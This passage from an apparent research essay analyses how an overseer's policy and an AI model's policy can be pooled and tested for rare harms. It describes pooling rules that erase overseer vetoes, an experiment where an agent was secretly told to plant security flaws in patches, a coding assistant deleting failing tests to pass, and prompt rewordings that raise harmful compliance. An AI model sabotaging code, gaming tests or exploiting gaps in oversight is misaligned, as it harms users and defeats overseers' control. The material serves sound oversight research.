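2. It follows that E[y · q] = w · E[p₁²] + (1 − w) · E[p₂²].
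3. Expanding the square gives q² = w · p₁² + (1 − w) · p₂² − w(1 − w) · (p₁ − p₂)².
4. Therefore E[y · q] − E[q²] = w(1 − w) · E[(p₁ − p₂)²].

If q were calibrated, the left side would be zero. But if the forecasters ever disagree, the right side is positive, so q can't be calibrated. The positive sign also means that, on the whole, events with a high pooled probability happen more often than the pool predicts, and events with a low one happen less often.

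Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to forecasts of any numerical quantity and showed that averaging tends to widen distributions. This helps when the original forecasts are too narrow. Suppose two models each claim 99% confidence but are right only 80% of the time, independently of each other. When they agree, their shared answer is right 94% of the time. Averaging gives that answer 99%, and multiplying gives it 99.99%. When they disagree, averaging gives 50%, which is correct. Overconfidence among forecasters may partly explain why linear pooling is popular.

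Gneiting and Ranjan compare three corrections. Generalized linear pools average a transformed version of the probabilities, such as their logarithms. Spread-adjusted pools narrow or widen each distribution before averaging, which makes sense for temperatures but not for a choice between repairs. The beta-transformed linear pool averages first, then applies the cumulative curve of a beta distribution with two adjustable parameters to the result. The curve changes nothing when both parameters are 1. Setting both to 3 raises 80% to 94.2% and leaves 50% unchanged, which is almost exactly the correction required for the two independent signals.

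The right parameters depend on how much evidence the forecasters share, so someone has to estimate them from past forecasts and outcomes. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes estimating them jointly with the weights by maximum likelihood, and reports studies in which the transformed pool was better calibrated than ordinary linear pools. The transformed pool is still less common than the linear pool, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025).

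Applying this repair to a policy can break a limit that the linear pool keeps. With both parameters at 3, an action that both policies take 60% of the time rises to 68%. Rates below one half fall, so if both policies delete 1% of the time, the rate drops to about 0.001%. But the transformation can't restore a veto, because any action with a positive probability in the linear pool keeps a positive probability.

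### What the overseer and the model share

Dietrich and List conclude that the right rule depends on the information behind the opinions. Geometric pooling is suitable if everyone has the same information and differs only in how they interpret it. Multiplicative pooling is suitable if people share a common starting point and everything else each person knows is private. Dietrich and List think linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of using evidence. Their division leaves out many cases. When some members of a larger group share information that others lack, the correct rule is more complicated, and when private pieces of evidence are correlated, the argument for multiplying fails.

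A trusted model and the model it oversees have probably learned from much of the same text, so they may share a mistaken belief about a programming library. Their agreement should then raise confidence very little. If the overseer has run the program and the model has only read the code, their evidence overlaps less. A designer can bring them closer to the case of shared evidence, where geometric pooling is appropriate for their beliefs, by giving both the same files and test results before reading off o and m.

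Geometric pooling can be dangerous for combining policies even where it is sensible for combining beliefs. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, give an example with three possible outcomes. One expert assigns them probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and the other assigns 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Geometric pooling with equal weights gives the third outcome 94.6%. This is reasonable for calibrated forecasters, since one has found strong evidence against the first outcome and the other against the second. But if the outcomes are actions and the third is deleting the test, pooling two policies that each delete it about half the time produces a policy that deletes it almost every time.

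### How fine-tuning changes a model's calibration

A pooled belief also depends on how well calibrated its inputs are, and fine-tuning changes that. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback make their calibration worse, even when accuracy rises. This is partly due to the conversational format, because tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. Another cause is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2. It likewise found that the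 base version was well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, and it found signs that later training had undone this.

The formula for the KL optimum shows how overconfidence can arise. Suppose a calibrated reference model assigns an answer 80% probability. If the reward model scores that answer 0.2 higher than the alternative and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(2), or 7.4, and the answer's probability rises to 97%. Such answers are still right only 80% of the time. Raising the tuned probabilities to the power 0.41 and rescaling would restore the original 80%, but an engineer has to estimate the exponent from data.

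Calibration also depends on the kind of training. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards improved performance more than supervised fine-tuning did, but it left the models overconfident. The paper traces part of the problem to the token that states the decision. By then the written reasoning has determined the answer, so the token's probability carries no information about uncertainty. An estimate of m from a single decision token will therefore often be near 0% or 100%. Running the model many times and counting its decisions at least captures the variation between lines of reasoning. The paper instead adjusts the decision-token probabilities during training, which improved calibration and kept the accuracy gains.

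A deliberate attempt to damage a model's calibration had little measurable effect. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to agree with planted wrong answers. On 1,000 test questions, its expected calibration error was 0.006 higher than the base model's, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.41). This measure groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Matrix scaling, a correction fitted after training, reduced the error by 40–64% in all the versions tested. Calibrating a tuned model before pooling it therefore looks worthwhile, whatever caused its miscalibration.

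### Matching the overseer's frequencies

Training on people's behaviour can improve calibration, which is useful when a model has to stand in for a human overseer. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), researchers fine-tuned language models to predict people's next "like". An 8-billion-parameter model reached an expected calibration error of 0.0056, and a 3-billion-parameter one reached 0.0087. The larger model's error, about half a percentage point, is small for common choices, but it is half the true rate for an act that the overseer performs 1% of the time. It is almost no evidence of how accurate the model is on acts that the overseer never performs.

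Even if o is exact, a pool generally won't reproduce it. Under linear pooling, the gap for any event is

c(A) − o(A) = (1 − w) · ( m(A) − o(A) )

The largest gap between the combined policy's probability for an event and the overseer's is (1 − w) times one minus the overlap between the two original policies, where w is the overseer's weight. The coding assistant's two policies overlap by 3%, so the overseer needs about 99% of the weight to keep every event within one percentage point of the overseer's rate. The combined policy c matches the overseer's policy o on every frequency in every situation only if c = o, and then the model contributes nothing. It therefore makes sense to require a match with the overseer on particular hazards, but not on the choice of repair, where the model's choice may be better.

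Overall frequencies can also match while the behaviour is wrong. Suppose the overseer deletes a failing test only when it checks a feature that no longer exists, which is true of 1% of failing tests. An assistant that deletes a random 1% of failing tests has the same overall rate, but almost all its deletions are mistakes. Detecting this requires comparing the deletion rates separately for obsolete and current tests.

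Some developers can't sample from a pool directly and can only instruct a model to act at certain rates. Such instructions work better after training. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that 12 models sampled closer to the requested probabilities after fine-tuning on synthetic mathematical distributions. The improvement carried over to new distributions and to requests in ordinary language.

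### Setting weights by judgement

The simplest way to choose w is to start from a limit on harm. Suppose the model takes a harmful act 10% of the time and the overseer's policy, a trusted language model, gives it one in a million. The two otherwise divide their probability in the same proportions. The combined rates are then:

| Overseer's weight | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
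| 10% | 9% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.0003% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

If the designer will accept a rate of 0.1%, linear pooling requires a weight of 99% on the overseer's policy, and geometric pooling requires less than 50%. The designer has to estimate the model's rate and repeat the calculation for each hazard. The calculation doesn't help with hazards that both policies share.

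A developer who tunes β to get the best benchmark score is also choosing the reference policy's weight, usually without measuring what happens to rare acts.

A formula can also set the weights without outcome data. *Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities* (Kárný, 2026) derives one from the principle of minimum relative entropy, which favours the distribution closest to a starting approximation among those that respect the other sources. The resulting rule pools geometrically within each region of outcomes, with exponents between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and linearly across regions. With one region and the overseer's policy as the starting approximation, the formula gives the weight that minimizes Z, the total before rescaling. At that weight, KL(c‖o) equals KL(c‖m), so the pool is equally far from both policies.

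Choosing the weights that minimize Z is a reasonable compromise between two descriptions of the same fact, but a poor choice for the coding assistant. The formula gives equal weights, where Z is 0.208 and the assistant deletes the test 4.8% of the time. Since the deletion rate is 0.01/Z at every weight, minimizing Z maximizes the deletion rate.

### Learning weights from outcomes

If someone later finds out which repair was right, a program can learn the weights from the record. It needs a scoring rule, a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. Under the quadratic rule, for example, a forecast of 70% scores 0.82 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects to score 0.58 by reporting it, but only 0.50 by exaggerating to 90%.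 The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, match each proper scoring rule with a pooling rule, pairing the quadratic rule with linear pooling and the logarithmic rule with geometric pooling. The matching pool guarantees the largest possible improvement in score over picking one expert at random according to the weights, and the improvement is the same whichever outcome occurs. In the thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman takes this connection as a sign that people have somewhat overlooked geometric pooling, which is much less common than linear pooling.

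For geometric pooling, the guaranteed improvement is −log Z. For the coding assistant with equal weights, this is 1.57, the logarithm of 4.8, which is the factor by which the pool raises the agreed deletion rate. The pooled forecast scores better because it gives every possible outcome, including deletion, more probability than the weighted geometric average does. When the pool is used as a policy, that extra probability makes the assistant delete the test more often. So a good score for the pool as a forecast is not evidence that it is safe as a policy.

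Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that the score of the matching pool is a concave function of the weights, so a program that keeps adjusting the weights to raise the score won't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the global one. For bounded scores, the program's total shortfall against the best fixed weights in hindsight (its regret) grows at most in proportion to √T over T rounds, so the bound on the average shortfall per round falls to a tenth after 100 times as many rounds.

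The logarithmic score has no lower bound, which makes learning harder because one confident mistake by an expert with a large weight can lower the total score by more than all the later rounds can recover. In their later paper, Neyman and Roughgarden solve this problem by assuming that every expert is calibrated, or at least never understates a probability by more than a constant factor. Their algorithm then has an expected regret of at most a constant times √T · log T. It must choose the weights before it receives the forecasts, because otherwise it could choose weights that reproduce the result of some other rule. With forecasts of 90% and 50%, for example, it could pick the weights that produce the linear average, 70%.

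The weights add up to 1, and the update rule keeps each of them above zero, so an exact zero from the overseer remains a veto. But the calibration assumption fits vetoes badly, because a calibrated forecaster gives zero only to events that never happen, and an overseer may forbid an act that would succeed. Suppose the record counts whatever cleared the error as the right answer, and deleting the test cleared it. An overseer's policy that gave deletion a probability of one in a billion gets a log score of −20.7 on that case, and the program lowers the overseer's weight. It is safer to score only factual questions, such as which repair removed the bug, and to enforce prohibitions separately.

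### Treating the model's policy as evidence

An overseer can also treat what the model does as an observation and update on it. Statisticians call this supra-Bayesian pooling. By Bayes' rule, the overseer's new probability for x is proportional to

(prior probability of x) · (probability of the model's report if x is true)

Suppose the overseer is 60% sure that rewriting is the right repair, and the model proposes rewriting. In past cases, the model proposed rewriting 90% of the time when rewriting was right and 60% of the time when reverting was right. The overseer's odds of 1.5 should rise by a factor of 0.9/0.6 to 2.25, which is 69%. If the model's own policy gives rewriting 98%, geometric pooling with equal weights would return 90%, and multiplicative pooling from even odds would return 99%. Neither rule corrects for the model's tendency to propose rewriting even when reverting is right,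 which accounts for much of the 98%. If the model always proposed rewriting, its proposal would carry no information and the overseer would stay at 60%.

This approach fits oversight well because it separates what the overseer believes from what it permits. The overseer learns from the model about which repair works and then decides what to allow, so no proposal can make a forbidden act acceptable.

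Its weakness is the amount of knowledge it requires. Koliander and colleagues explain that whoever combines the reports needs to know how the reports depend on the truth and on each other, and that most early work assumed normally distributed errors. Dietrich and List doubt that such a rich model would be available in practice or that a group could agree on it. For one overseer and a short list of repairs, a table of past cases may be enough. The table has to separate cases by the overseer's opinion, because the model's proposal adds less when both rely on the same error message. The table also goes out of date whenever developers retrain the model, and it would be misleading if the model behaved well only while someone was compiling it.

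### Weights fitted for accuracy

Fitting weights directly to performance is more practical, but it can remove the overseer's protection. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, propose the sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP:

c(x) ∝ p₁(x)^ω₁ · p₂(x)^ω₂ · …

Each p is either a language model or a distribution made by exponentiating a reward. The formula has the form of geometric pooling, but the exponents can be any real numbers. A large exponent concentrates the pool on the responses to which its source gives the highest probability, and a negative exponent makes the pool favour responses to which its source gives low probability.

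To set the exponents, the program draws several candidate responses to each of a small set of questions with known answers. It starts every exponent at 1 and adjusts them all in 500 small steps to raise the share of correct answers that the pool would select. It then fixes the exponents and uses them on new questions.

One experiment paired LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, with an artificial reward whose accuracy the researchers could vary. They fitted the exponents on 200 multiple-choice science questions and tested them on another 4,041. Answers sampled from LLaVA alone were correct 63.4% of the time. The pool generally did better than either LLaVA or the reward alone. When the reward's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly that of random guessing, its fitted exponent was negative. This helped because it made the pool less likely to choose the answers the reward favored,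 which were usually wrong.

A second experiment pooled four small language models on school mathematics. One model wrote up to 200 candidate solutions, and all four scored them by their average log-probability per token. The researchers again used 200 questions for fitting and tested the result on 1,119 others. Each column of the table gives the exponents fitted when a different model wrote the candidates:

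| | Gemma-3 writes | Qwen2 writes | Qwen3 writes | Phi-3.5 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of Gemma-3 | −0.038 | −9.44 | −3.55 | 4.65 |
| Exponent of Qwen2 | 2.55 | −2.36 | 12.7 | 6.81 |
| Exponent of Qwen3 | 10.2 | 1.94 | 17.0 | 6.12 |
| Exponent of Phi-3.5 | 33.9 | 35.0 | 17.1 | 8.82 |
| Writer's accuracy alone | 43.7% | 44.1% | 63.6% | 81.5% |

SLOP tended to beat selecting candidates by any single model's score or by the plain sum of the scores. The exception was Phi-3.5, the strongest of the four models, for which every method gave only a slight improvement. For Gemma-3 and Qwen2, the exponent of the reference model, which wrote the candidates, was negative.

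The negative exponents don't reverse the reference model's vetoes, because the program can pick only responses that the reference model generated. With n candidates, no response therefore becomes more than n times as probable as it was under that model. Averaging over tokens also weakens their effect. For a 200-token solution, the fitted exponent of −2.36 lowers the effective exponent on the reference model's probability for the whole solution only from 1 to about 0.98.

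The danger is much greater if the overseer only scores the candidates. Suppose Gemma-3 were the overseer, with an exponent of −9.44, and Qwen2 wrote the candidates. If Gemma-3 gave one candidate a tenth of the probability it gave another, and the other models scored both equally, the less acceptable candidate would get almost three billion (10^9.44) times the weight. A program that samples from the formula exactly, as in the science experiment, would also lose the reference model's protection if that model's exponent became negative.

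Fitting can remove a veto even when no exponent is negative. In the science experiment, when the reward was very accurate, the reference model's fitted exponent was close to zero, because following the reward was enough. At an exponent of zero, the reference contributes a factor of 1 to every response, so it can no longer veto any of them. The fitting objective doesn't prevent this, since it counts only correct answers. The record is also unlikely to contain the acts that matter most. Even with 200 candidates for each of 200 questions, a one-in-a-million response would appear only about 4% of the time.

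Keeping the overseer's exponent at or above a fixed positive minimum prevents the reversal. If the exponent is below the minimum after a fitting step, the program raises it to the minimum. An act with an overseer probability of zero then keeps a probability of zero, as long as the factors from the other sources are finite. Wang and colleagues tested a similar constraint on the reward and found that performance fell gradually to the reference model's level as the reward got worse. The only drawback was that the pool could no longer benefit from inverting a bad reward.

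When the overseer's probability for an act is tiny but not zero, the size of the overseer's exponent matters as well as its sign. With an exponent of 0.05, a probability of one in a million only halves the act's weight. Even an exponent of 1 may not be enough if the other exponents are large. If another model with an exponent of 35 assigns a forbidden act twice the probability of the alternative, that act gains a factor of 2^35, about 34 billion, which outweighs the overseer's factor of one in a million. A designer should therefore also limit the other exponents, or set the probability of named prohibited acts to zero before pooling.

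### Tuning objections to an error target

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the overseers' influence while the system runs. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, starts with a list of candidate actions that includes a safe default, a₀. The agent gives each action a a usefulness score U(a), and each overseer i gives it a score qᵢ(a). The program then chooses the action with the highest value of

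U(a) − λ · Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The sum measures how differently the overseers rate the action and the default, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The formula uses absolute differences, so it also penalizes an action that the overseers rate higher than the default.

After each action, the program observes the loss, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise in the simplest case, and updates λ:

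new λ = λ + η · (loss − target)

With a step size η of 0.3 and a target of 5%, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. The changes balance when there are 19 safe actions for every violation, a violation rate of 5%.

Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions the average loss is at most

target + ( (λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1 ) / T

where λ_safe is a value high enough that the program always chooses the default. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. It assumes that the default never causes a loss and that the overseers always rate other actions at least slightly differently from it. If λ_safe is 3 and λ starts at 0, the extra term is 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.1 points after 11,000.

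The main experiment used 300 real software issues. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each, with different amounts of effort. In about half the issues, the researchers secretly told the agent to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers, each a call to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, saw the patch and four random files from the repository. The default was the patch written with the least effort.

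| Setting | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but the benefit was small. At a target of 5%, it solved about seven more issues than the default and chose 15 flawed patches. The tradeoff was better in a text-based adventure game with ethical choices, where violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% at a target of 15% and the agent's reward stayed about the same.

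In the general algorithm, the overseers' weight λ can become negative after a run of safe actions, and the program would then favour the actions that the overseers rate most differently from the default. Overman and Bayati prevented this in the software experiment by never letting λ fall below zero. This constraint doesn't weaken the bound, because it can only make λ larger than the plain update would.

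A target rate still differs from a veto, because the program keeps reducing λ as long as nothing goes wrong and so tends to use up the violations the target allows. The controller also depends on someone noticing each violation. If reviewers found only half the flawed patches, the controller could hold the observed rate at 5% while the true rate was 10%. Overman and Bayati show that limited delays and random errors that average zero do little harm, but flaws that reviewers systematically miss don't average out. They also warn that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, since λ rises only after a loss.

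## Testing whether a combined policy keeps its limits

The limits proved so far hold for formulas, which a finished system only approximates. Fine-tuning may stop short of the KL optimum, a sampler with few particles only approximates its target distribution, and code that enforces a cap can contain a bug. The system itself therefore needs testing in the configuration that will be used.

### What sampling can show

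The simplest test runs the system n times and counts harmful outputs. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n, which is 4.9% for p = 1% and n = 300. If 300 independent trials are all clean, the rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general the upper bound is about 3/n, so bounding a rate at one in a million takes about three million clean trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) stresses the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. By the same rule, supporting the first figure takes 3,000 clean trials and the second takes 300,000.

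How low a bound needs to be depends on how much the system will be used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries. At a million requests a day, a bound of 1% allows 10,000 harmful outputs daily.

Checking a shared cap shouldn't require a run with no violations. A coding assistant that deletes the test exactly 1% of the time meets a 1% cap, but it has only a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a deletion. If its true rate is 0.5%, it typically takes about 1,200 trials, with around six deletions, to bring the upper confidence limit on that rate below 1%. The inflated rate of 4.8% under geometric pooling is much easier to detect, since 300 trials would contain about 14 deletions.

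The trials also have to be independent. Thirty runs on each of ten failing tests provide little evidence about an eleventh. If the system draws one policy per episode, 100 steps of one episode count as only one trial of that draw.

Sampling a system's outputs, however many times, cannot show that the probability of a forbidden command is exactly zero. An engineer can check a veto directly by feeding the command to the system and reading off the probability it assigns. A positive probability means that the veto step is missing or that a later step, such as averaging with another policy, undoes it. The check covers only the wordings that someone has listed.

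### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling, the reweighting method described earlier, can also measure how often a rare harm occurs. We draw outputs from a proposal q under which the harm is common, and count each harmful output y as c(y)/q(y) instead of 1. The average over all draws is an unbiased estimate of the harm's probability under c, provided q gives positive probability to every harmful output that c can produce.

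The model's own policy can often serve as the proposal for testing a combined policy. In the earlier example, where the model does harm 10% of the time and the overseer's policy does harm one time in a million, the equal-weight geometric pool does harm 0.033% of the time. A thousand draws from the pool would probably contain no harmful acts, but a thousand from the model would contain about 100. Counting each of those as 0.0033 of a harmful act gives the pool's rate of harm to within about 10%. The error is larger for long texts, because the weights vary from one text to the next.

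In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made their proposal by adding a vector to a model's internal activations to weaken its refusals. They could also mix in the original model at each token, so that the proposal could produce anything the original model might write. Their estimates matched brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Testing one response per request missed most of the requests the model sometimes complied with. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave one response by always choosing the most likely token, but the brute-force counts showed that it complied with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random samples.

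The method is unreliable when the proposal fails in different ways from the system under test. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, used the guidance formula to undo a fine-tune, giving the safer model a negative weight so that its failures became frequent. In one coding task the true failure rate was 0.012%, and reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low. The amplified sample contained none of the failing programs found by direct sampling. The 95% confidence interval lay far below the true rate, so it did not reveal the error.

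Their main method extrapolates instead. As the guidance strength falls, the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly along a straight line. The line's slope equals the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the failing texts change with guidance strength, so one batch of 1,024 labelled outputs gives both a point on the line and its slope. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to a few in 100,000. The worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. All the tests used one 8-billion-parameter model on short pieces of code.

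Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, had already fitted such a line. They pooled a model geometrically, token by token, with a version of itself whose refusals had been removed, and measured the failure rate at several weights. The 30× saving comes from a test of separating prompts the model sometimes complies with from those it doesn't, which is easier than estimating the rates accurately. A reader's comment on their post describes a case where the line misleads. Suppose the safe model calls the user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 responses and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the unsafe version uses only "numbskull". The line then gives an estimate of one in a million, although the true rate of insults is 11 times higher.

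In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the mismatch by sampling only from the system under test. Their program pauses at intervals and groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in harm. It copies texts in groups that have few, drops some from groups that have many, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is right on average no matter how badly the program groups the texts, but it can be very noisy. When the true rate was 1.24 in 100,000, the better settings averaged close to it over 40 runs, but single runs had a standard deviation of at least 2 in 100,000.

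### Estimates from a network's internals

All of these methods need to produce some failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there may be too many possible inputs to find failures by searching, and calls for estimates of risk that don't depend on finding a bad input.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested both approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice, using tokens for which the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities from 4.3 billion random inputs and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Their importance sampling used gradients to find inputs that favour the token. Their main alternative recorded the network's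 final activations on ordinary inputs and split each into a part that pushes towards the token and a remainder. It then combined every such part with every remainder, as if the two were independent, turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

Importance sampling was more accurate than the recombination method, and both were more accurate than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for the recombination method, because searching for bad inputs fails when they are too hard to find. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found on the same benchmark that input searches often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method's estimates were too high. Their own method moves through the space of activations in stages, each closer to the rare output. It was usually the most accurate when over-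 and underestimates were penalized equally, but the recombination method did better when underestimates were penalized much more. An estimate that errs upwards may be the better choice for a safety limit.

These results concern single tokens from small models, not an agent's actions. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the probability from the network's weights. This beats sampling once the probability is below one divided by the number of samples, but the paper covers only random, untrained networks. For a geometric pool of two language models with the same vocabulary, the pooled logits are a linear function of both models' final activations. An engineer could therefore join the two sets of activations and apply the recombination method to the pool, though none of these papers tests this.

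### Extrapolating to deployment

A deployed system receives far more prompts than any test includes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test prompt produces the harm, even if it never does so in the test. It then fits a line to the ten largest estimates, on a scale where a straight line means that the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

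In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In the main test of the worst prompt, across all combinations of sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were within that range, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. The method assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts.

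Even then, the forecast fails if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it to predict how likely a response to real user prompts marked as toxic was to begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model guards a password, this training cut the squared error about 60-fold. A geometric pool seems especially prone to this failure, because when the two policies barely overlap on a rare kind of prompt, pooling can multiply a risk they share.

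Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from real prompts instead. At OpenAI, they took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it. Predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall, but the simulation was better for most behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. An operator could test a combined policy in the same way by replaying past tasks through it.

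### Logging the ratio to the overseer

When the overseer's policy is a language model, a combined policy allows a check that needs no judge of harm. For each output y to a prompt x, the program records

log( c(y | x) / o(y | x) )

A fine-tuned network or a token-level pool gives both probabilities directly, but with a particle sampler the engineer has to estimate the total before rescaling.

The largest values matter most. Suppose the largest ratio among 3,000 independent outputs is 50. By the 3/n rule, with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of the system's outputs have a higher ratio. It follows that for every event A,

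c(A) ≤ 50 · o(A) + 0.1%

where both rates are averages over prompts like those in the test. This bound, derived here, covers harms that nobody has named, but the 0.1% shrinks only with more trials.

An infinite value means the system produced an output to which the overseer gives zero probability, so the veto has failed. If the design includes a ratio cap, a value above it points to a bug. If the whole response exceeds the cap but no single token does, the program has applied the cap to each token separately. If single tokens also exceed it, the program may be rescaling the probabilities after capping them. In a fine-tuned system, large ratios on the highest-reward outputs suggest that training has reinforced an error in the reward.

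A large ratio can also be harmless. Under geometric pooling with equal weights, the coding assistant rewrites the function 48 times as often as the overseer would and deletes the test 4.8 times as often. The first increase is the model's legitimate contribution. To recognise that the second is a fault, the program should also log m/o, the ratio of the model's probability to the overseer's, which is 1 for deletion because both policies delete the test equally often. If an action is more probable in the combination than under either policy, rescaling caused the increase.

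The average of the logged values estimates KL(c‖o), and comparing it with the maximum shows whether the system departs from the overseer in a few large ways or many small ones. In the earlier example where a one-in-a-million response rises to 9.5%, the average is 1.0 and the maximum is 11.5. A quantilizer that keeps the best 37% of the overseer's outputs has the same average, but its maximum is also 1.0. A low average with a high maximum therefore indicates that a few responses depart sharply from the overseer's policy, and someone should read those one by one. If both are high, the overseer's weight may be too low, or the two policies may word the same actions differently. If both are low, the system stays close to the overseer and shares the overseer's faults, which the ratio can't reveal.

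### Measuring overlap and regrouping outcomes

Before choosing a rule that abstains when the overseer's and model's policies disagree, a designer should measure how much the two policies overlap on real prompts. The designer can estimate the overlap by drawing actions from the overseer's policy and averaging min{1, m(x)/o(x)}, where m(x) and o(x) are the probabilities that the model's and overseer's policies give to action x. Since each value lies between 0 and 1, 400 independent draws estimate the true overlap to within about five percentage points at the 95% level.

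If the overlap is low for texts but high for actions, the policies differ mainly in wording, and the rule should compare actions. If it is low for both, the policies disagree about what to do, perhaps because they received different information, and the system will abstain often. An average overlap of 90% might mean slight disagreement on every prompt or complete disagreement on one in ten, so the designer should also look at the lowest values.

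Repeating the test with outcomes grouped differently can expose two other faults. The first is that a geometric pool depends on how the outcomes are grouped. An engineer can check for this by pooling over texts, pooling again over actions, and comparing the rates of a named hazard. In the earlier example of a shared deletion command and differently worded explanations, the rate is about 9% over texts and 1% over actions, so most of the 9% comes from the grouping. Under linear pooling the two rates should match, so a difference would indicate the second fault, a bug.

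The other fault is defining harm too narrowly. The assistant described at the start deleted the test in three ways. If counting all three, instead of only the removal of the file, doubles the measured rate, a filter built on the narrower definition misses half the deletions. Measuring the broader harm requires new samples if the old ones came from a proposal aimed at the narrower one. When Liu, Didier and colleagues reused such samples for a broader definition of toxic text, two earlier methods gave estimates about 60% too low. Their own method was off by 1% to 14%.

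### Prompts chosen by an adversary

A test on ordinary prompts measures average behavior, while an adversary looks for the prompt that produces the worst behavior. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss such a prompt, but an attacker needs to find only one.

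The search for a prompt that gets a harmful answer can be short. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a rewording raised Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An attacker who sent that version ten times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that deliberately attacking a model finds failures but doesn't give their probability, which depends on the chosen distribution of prompts.

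A limit that holds for each prompt separately still holds when an attacker chooses the prompt, but it depends on how the overseer's policy responds to that prompt. Under a ratio cap of C, the probability of harm on prompt x is at most C · o(harm | x), where o is the overseer's policy, and the attacker's prompt may raise the overseer's probability too. Testers should therefore attack the overseer's policy as well as the combined one. If the system pools geometrically, they should also search for prompts on which the two policies overlap very little, since an attacker could use those to raise a risk that both policies keep low.

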